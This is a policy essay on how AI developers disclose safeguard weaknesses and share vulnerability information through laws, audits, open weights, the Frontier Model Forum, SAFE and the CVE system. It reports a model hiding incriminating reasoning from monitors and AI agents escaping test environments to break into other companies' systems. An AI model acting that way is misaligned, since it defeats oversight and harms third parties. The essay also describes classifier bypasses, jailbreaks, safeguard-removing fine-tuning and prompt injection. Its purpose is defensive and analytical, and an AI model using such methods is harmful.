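Some of the admissions do little to weaken the companies' security. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests because the company has chosen a wide safety margin. Attackers could discover this with a few queries. OpenAI's admission about monitoring is more sensitive. Its monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and Astra is better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of that reasoning. Customers who rely on similar monitors need to know this. OpenAI found the problem mostly by instructing the model to evade its monitors, so the tests don't show how often the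 problem occurs in normal use.

Publishing results also makes mistakes easier to correct. OpenAI revised its card several times in September. It replaced health scores from a misconfigured test and added a warning that observing no failures doesn't prove that a model is reliable everywhere.

### What the law requires

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is worded much like the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three place their main duties on companies with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models.

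| | Main duties start | What the public sees | What others see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A state emergency office gets summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models |
| New York | January 2027 | The same, but the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles risks | An office of the state's financial regulator gets similar summaries |
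| Illinois | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | The same as in California, plus a redacted audit report | An independent auditor gets unredacted documents |
| EU code | August 2025, with enforcement due a year later | Summaries, where they are necessary to assess or reduce serious risks | The EU's AI Office can request detailed descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards |

All three states let developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts something must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years. This works well for a classifier's threshold, because readers learn that the developer has withheld it without learning its value. The exception for trade secrets is harder to justify on security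 grounds.

None of the three laws specifically requires developers to publish how often their safeguards fail. The laws require summaries of "catastrophic" risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A prompt injection that makes an assistant forward one customer's private emails falls far below that threshold. Developers therefore still largely decide whether to publish the facts that would help ordinary customers most.

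The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of that revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger incentive to comply.

The EU code lets developers leave out of their public documents any details that would make their safeguards less effective, but the AI Office can privately ask for a full account of those safeguards and of the model's architecture. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can choose another way to show that they comply with the underlying law. The European Commission notes that the security chapter concerns only a small number of companies.

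The American rules may not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the California and New York laws could conflict with a presidential order that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### Telling different people different amounts

A tester who tries to break a safeguard needs to know more about it than a customer does. Anthropic lets some outside evaluators test versions of its models with and without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. The version without this training shows what the model could do if the safeguards failed, and the version with it shows how well the safeguards resist attack.

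Testers without special access can't measure a model's abilities separately from the effects of its safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how outsiders ran a test called Agents' Last Exam on Fable 5. The model succeeded on 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself, but the safeguards diverted other tasks to an older model, which succeeded on 17.6 percent. The combined score of 22.0 percent measures the performance customers get, but not what Fable 5 can do on its own.

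Government testers have received much more. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave American and British government teams early versions of its classifiers, documents about their design, and the scores the classifiers assigned to messages. The testers found that a false claim that a human had already reviewed the content could get it past a classifier. They also developed a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations, and Anthropic redesigned the affected part of the system instead of just blocking that attack.

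Attackers might have found these weaknesses on their own. Anthropic doesn't say how long that would have taken, and it chose which findings to publish. Still, this is how sharing secrets with testers should work. The testers had information that would have been dangerous in the wrong hands, and the company had time to act on what they found.

Auditors check whether a company does what it says. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of California's law would have required them from 2030, a delay meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final version has no such requirement.

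The Illinois auditor can see the unredacted version of everything the developer has published with redactions. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and can require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The state gets a redacted copy too, so a private firm that the developer chooses and pays may see more than the government does.

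An audit also can't show that a defence works. The auditor has to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own safety framework. A company that promised little could pass easily. But the same section of the act contains the rule about redactions, so auditors, unlike readers of the public version, should be able to object when a company has hidden something merely because it was embarrassing.

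Testers and auditors can also leak what they learn, so developers should give them only what they need.

### The case for open weights

A developer that releases a model's weights gives everyone white-box access. Researchers can study how the model works, use gradients to look for weaknesses, and test possible fixes without asking permission. Companies can train the model to resist the attacks they expect and run it on their own machines.

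OpenAI has also released a safety classifier this way, and says in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* that it wants feedback from researchers to improve the model. Attackers can practise on the same classifier, but it judges content according to a written policy supplied by each company using it. A company can keep its policy private and change it at any time, which makes the policy a little like a key, though a weak one because attackers can guess most of what a sensible policy forbids.

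Open weights also protect users from decisions made by the developer or a government. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to both models stopped on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive. Customers who depended on them had to wait or find a replacement. Nobody could have switched off copies on customers' own computers. Open weights also offer more privacy. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, points out that anyone who uses Fable has to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

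### The case against open weights

The same facts are drawbacks to someone who worries about misuse. Once people have copied a dangerous model, a government can't withdraw it. The developer doesn't have 30 days of records to examine, and it can't decide who uses the model first. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers and then expand access for defenders. It can do this only while the model stays on its servers.

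Safeguards are also harder to repair once a model's weights are public. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards because they often reacted to everyday health questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced switches to the less capable model by about 85 percent in biology. Anthropic could make this change for all users at once, and could tighten a safeguard the same way, whereas someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model will keep the old version.

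An attacker can also remove the safeguards himself, usually by fine-tuning the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that safeguards added after a model's main training had generally failed within a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. They instead filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and their other abilities didn't suffer.

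This is the best evidence that a safeguard can last in an open-weight model, but filtering has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example from a web search. Filtering should work better for specialised facts than for general skills. A developer could hardly remove everything that helps with cyberattacks without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

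A developer can instead assume that the safeguards will fail and test how much harm the model could then do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took this approach in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before the company released its gpt-oss models, they fine-tuned one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company did not consider highly dangerous in either area. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

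This is a better test than measuring how often the released version refuses, because an attacker doesn't have to use that version. But if developers compare each new model only with those already available, the risk can grow a great deal through small increases without any single release looking reckless. A developer should therefore also set a fixed limit before testing the model.

For models well below such a limit, the benefits of open weights probably outweigh the risks. For a model like Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, the case for keeping the weights secret is much stronger. OpenAI can still publish how often its safeguards fail and let outside testers study them. Keeping the weights secret also lets it correct a mistake after release.

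## How defenders share information, and what prevents it

When a developer discovers a weakness in its own model, its competitors' models may well have the same one, because attacks often transfer between models. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* argues that a report of such a flaw should often go to a dozen or more organisations. If twelve other companies each have a 25 percent chance of having the weakness, the discovery is useful, on average, to three of them as well as to the company that made it. About three-quarters of the benefit then goes to companies that didn't pay for the search.

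Attackers share their discoveries fairly easily. They post jailbreaks on public forums, and one attacker's collection of a model's answers can save other attackers thousands of queries. Companies share less easily because they have to consider competitors, legal risk and their reputations.

### Two companies with one weakness each

Suppose that companies A and B each find one weakness a month, and each weakness also affects the other company's chatbot. A report is worth 5 to the company that receives it. It costs the sender 2, because engineers have to write it and lawyers have to check it. Each cell of the table gives A's monthly gain from sharing, followed by B's.

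| | B shares | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| A keeps quiet | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 more by keeping quiet than by sharing. The same is true of B, so neither company shares and both gain nothing, although each would have gained 3 if both had shared.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn studied this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), when the US government was encouraging industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). They showed that companies that share information can reach the same level of security at a lower cost. Without suitable incentives, however, each company will try to free ride by using the others' information and withholding its own.

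In their model, sharing also leads each company to spend less on security, but this doesn't necessarily make it less secure. If two companies each find ten weaknesses a month, all different, sharing gives both companies twenty. Each could then cut its search by 30 percent and still know of fourteen. If each cut its search by 60 percent, both would know of only eight, fewer than the ten each found before sharing.

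Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found instead that sharing and spending on security technology reinforce each other, and that sharing is more valuable for larger companies and in more competitive industries. Among AI developers, sharing might reduce some kinds of security spending and increase others. A report of a jailbreak saves the recipient the work of finding it, but the recipient still has to pay for retraining or a better filter.

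A and B may be able to cooperate if they deal with each other every month. Suppose A shares for as long as B does, and stops for good if B ever keeps quiet. B can then gain 5 once, or 3 every month. If δ is the probability that the arrangement lasts another month, B does at least as well by sharing when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 0.4.

This works only if A can tell that B is withholding information. B may have sent no report because it found nothing, and A can't check without seeing B's internal records. Information asymmetry therefore exists among defenders as well as between defenders and attackers.

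### Liability, competition and leaks

Sharing can cost a company much more than its engineers' time. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Suppose each report in the example has a 4 percent chance of provoking a lawsuit that costs the sender 100. The expected cost of sharing rises from 2 to 6, which is more than the 5 that a report is worth to the recipient. A and B would then be better off not sharing, even if they trusted each other completely, although their users might still have benefited from the reports.

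A company that reports many weaknesses may look less safe than its competitors when it has simply searched harder. A company also has less reason to warn a competitor about an attack if customers who leave the competitor afterward are likely to switch to its own product. But a notorious attack on one chatbot may make customers distrust all of them, which gives companies a reason to warn each other.

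Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals who meet to discuss jailbreaks could also discuss prices, or agree to turn away the same customers. The Slop's *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft* cites unnamed people who said that AI companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed them to share and wanted the government to clarify it.

Each additional company that receives a report makes a leak to attackers more likely. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the report before anyone has fixed the flaw, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent with five recipients and about 70 percent with 119. A small group is therefore safer for sharing a dangerous jailbreak that nobody can fix yet, while a large group is better for a warning that attackers could hardly use.

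### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a small group of this kind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded this non-profit organisation in 2023. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned data
- threats, such as likely attackers and their methods
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biology or cyberattacks.

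Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first phase. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve safeguards, test models or prepare for incidents. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. If so, the uncertainty The Slop describes may mostly concern information outside the agreement's three categories.

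The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that Forum members have shared collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies next. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that three members were also using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors.

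Information about distillation is easier to share than information about most attacks because the victims have similar interests. A distiller blocked by one company can move to another, so each company benefits from knowing which accounts and methods the others have seen. Reporting an attempt to copy a valuable model is also less embarrassing than reporting that the model helped someone plan an attack.

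But the six companies in the first phase don't include xAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in Timm and colleagues' tests, or any of the Chinese developers of open-weight models. An exchange among companies with large security teams may not reach the developers that need the information most.

### Incident databases and a proposed government centre

Public databases don't require membership. Anyone can read the AI Incident Database, for example, which collects reports of harm from AI systems. But these databases depend largely on incidents that have already become public, so they seldom contain the technical details a defender needs. They also omit most near misses, in which something went wrong but caused no harm. The people who maintain them don't agree on what counts as an incident.

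MITRE started a more private scheme, AI Incident Sharing, in October 2024. Organisations submit incidents, and trusted members receive anonymised information about them. MITRE considers submitters for membership, which gives organisations a reason to contribute. In the two-company example, a strict rule that only contributors receive reports would leave A with a choice between 3 and 0. But a company could still submit something trivial and withhold its important discoveries.

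The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would share information about threats to AI among operators of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure. Many of these operators use AI models but don't develop their own, so an exchange among developers doesn't include them. The Slop reports that the centre was also partly meant to deal with distillation, but by April 2026 AI developers were dealing with it through the Frontier Model Forum. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, called their cooperation a strong first step and argued that wider sharing would need more explicit government oversight.

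### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026, a much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting incidents that involve AI agents. NVIDIA had started the alliance, which by then had more than 120 member organisations. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped to draft the proposal.

The proposal followed incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. Hugging Face was one of the victims, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Such incidents matter to other defenders because another company's agent may do the same in similar circumstances.

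The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system that focuses on learning rather than blame. SAFE would examine the whole system around a model, including its tools, monitoring and human operators, and recommend protections that other organisations could test. No single company would control its findings, and it would use the same process for open and proprietary systems.

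Members would report an incident if an agent entered someone else's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator had become suspicious. An agent's belief that it was in a simulation would not exempt its operator from reporting. Members would also report certain near misses and keep records of the agent's prompts, actions and permissions. The draft sets these deadlines:

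| Deadline | What the member has to do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warn the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Describe what it has done to fix the problem |

SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others about safety problems. NASA holds the reports and removes the names, while a different agency enforces the rules and gives people who report some immunity from punishment. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* criticises the comparison with aviation, and both it and Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) note that SAFE has no equivalent protection.

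An NVIDIA executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. This is weak evidence, because NVIDIA founded the group and nobody had yet been required to report anything under the new rules. The requirement to publish within 30 days makes joining less attractive to companies that expect embarrassing incidents, so a voluntary system could attract mainly those with the least to report.

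The main progress on SAFE since August is that the alliance behind it has moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced the move on September 14. The move may ease a concern that Vaughan-Nichols (2026) raised in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* about a single company directing an industry group. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a draft open for comment. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it published the draft, so the developers whose models had caused the best-known incidents had not committed to reporting future ones.

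### Why software vulnerability records fit models badly

Defenders of ordinary software have a standard way to share information about flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, or CVE, gives each publicly known flaw a number and a short description. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds details, usually including the affected products and a severity score. A company can compare these records with a list of its software to see what it needs to update.

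A flaw in a model is harder to record in this way, partly because there may be no version to patch. A software record might state that version 4.1 is vulnerable and version 4.2 is not, but retraining a model may stop one wording of a jailbreak and leave others working. Developers can also change a hosted model without giving it a new version number, and an open-weight model may have thousands of modified copies, only some of which have the flaw. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who says that when an agent uses access it shouldn't have had, there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish.

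A model's behaviour also varies between runs. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* points out that claims about model flaws have to meet a standard of statistical evidence. If a jailbreak works in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. This variation makes repairs hard to confirm too. If a developer tries a jailbreak 20 times and it still works 5 percent of the time, there is a 36 percent chance that every attempt will fail, and the developer could easily conclude that it no longer works.

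Defenders also have no agreed way to score severity. CVE covers weaknesses that violate the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon may violate none of these, although the result could be very dangerous. The harm from prompt injection depends on the product. The same hidden instruction might spoil a summary in one product and cause another to send money to a criminal.

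NVIDIA concludes that CVE numbers usually shouldn't go to individual models, because the vulnerabilities are in the software that loads and uses the models. This policy makes sense when a company can fix the problem by restricting what an agent may do. OpenAI (2025) likewise assigns CVE numbers to technical security flaws that outsiders find in its products. But separate records for each product can hide a common cause. If fifty products build on the same vulnerable model, a company about to launch another needs to know that the model is vulnerable.

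A more useful record for a model would include how many attempts were made and how many succeeded, the settings and safeguards in place, and what the attacker gained. It would also include the date of the test, since a hosted model may have changed since then. Other defenders could then repeat the test on their own systems. The record should be private if it contains a working attack, as with any disclosure before a fix.

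### The overloaded database

The existing system for cataloguing vulnerabilities is already struggling with ordinary software. Submissions to CVE rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST figures in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026). NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't keep up.

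In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to complete every record in its National Vulnerability Database. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software. Other records can remain without a severity score or a list of affected products, so a company's automatic scanner may miss those flaws.

In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for an age of AI, in a consultation that closed on October 13. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), NIST asked whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are still good enough. But NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* mainly presents AI as a way to find and process software flaws. Improving the identifiers, names and scores would not by itself create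 a useful record for a jailbreak.

NIST is developing an AI tool, V-etalon, to help complete the records. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a guide for people who wanted to respond, warns that such tools could confidently list the wrong products or miss vulnerable ones. An attacker could also put a prompt injection in a flaw's description, which might lead the AI to corrupt the database that defenders rely on. The guide recommends that NIST publish error rates, label AI-generated entries and give people a way to correct them. These precautions would be just as necessary in a database of attacks on models, where many entries would contain text designed to manipulate AI.

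Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek argue in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities. They propose four structural changes to the wider CVE system.

### Gold Eagle and the shortage of repairs

Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse, is a test of whether central coordination can keep up. It deals with flaws in software rather than in models, but it faces the same difficulty of turning many reports into repairs. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026, and it started in July. The White House (2026) says that it uses advanced AI to reduce duplicate searches for flaws and tell defenders what to fix first. The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War run it with private companies that take part voluntarily.

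A month after the launch, security experts told Cybersecurity Dive that they had serious doubts about the programme. Reports enter through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, said the university's coordination centre doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size. She also warned that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. She objected to the Treasury's leading role because researchers and software makers had built decades of trust with the Carnegie Mellon centre and already worked with CISA. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, thought the government should rebuild CISA instead.

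The critics still saw a use for Gold Eagle. Moussouris said it could help if it checked reports before they reached programmers, removed duplicates and sent patches to everyone affected. The government also knows which flaws foreign spies and criminals are likely to exploit, so it can help operators of critical infrastructure decide what to fix first.

A clearinghouse can't help much if reports arrive faster than people can deal with them. If a team can handle 100 reports a week and 130 arrive, its backlog grows by 30 a week. After a year, 1,560 reports are waiting, and a new one waits more than 15 weeks if the team takes them in order. Sharing more information would then make the backlog worse, unless it helped the team put the dangerous flaws first or avoid repeating work.

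The CVE Program (2026) summarised a July forum on AI and software flaws. Participants said that volunteers who maintain open-source software were receiving long AI-written reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Some companies were receiving outside reports of flaws they had found themselves months earlier. A speaker from NVIDIA argued that finding flaws now took little effort and that organisations should invest more in checking and repairing them.

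The forum also gave reasons for optimism. Attackers use only a small fraction of published flaws, so the danger doesn't necessarily grow as fast as the number of flaws. AI can also speed up repairs. A speaker from Capital One said that about 80 percent of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them. Developers of AI models can't count on a similar gain yet, because repairs to a model are harder to check.

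### Whether sharing reduces harm

There is little evidence yet that sharing among AI companies has reduced harm. The Frontier Model Forum says that its first year of sharing led to concrete improvements in safety and security at its member companies, but it gives no figures for how many weaknesses members reported, how many they fixed as a result, or how quickly. The claim is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, and the organisation has an interest in showing that its programme works.

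The tests by Timm and colleagues, more than a year after the agreement began, suggest that sharing has not been enough to make members equally secure. Google's Gemini was much easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, although all three developers belong to the Forum. This doesn't show that sharing failed, because outsiders don't know which techniques the members had shared, and Gemini might have done even worse without them. But suitable defences were already public, so lack of information was probably not the main problem.

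SAFE can't provide evidence until it starts collecting reports. Moussouris urged the government to record conditions at the start of Gold Eagle, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had helped. Counting shared reports would not be enough, because a company can receive warnings without acting on them.

Companies could test the value of sharing directly. They could collect moderately harmful jailbreaks that one company had found, then share a random half immediately and the other half three months later. Just before sharing the second half, they would measure how often the jailbreaks in each half still worked on the other companies' models. If those in the first half worked less often, sharing would be the likely reason. Companies might not want rivals to see their results, but a neutral body could publish only the average. The test would have to exclude the most dangerous jailbreaks,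 because nobody should withhold those for an experiment.
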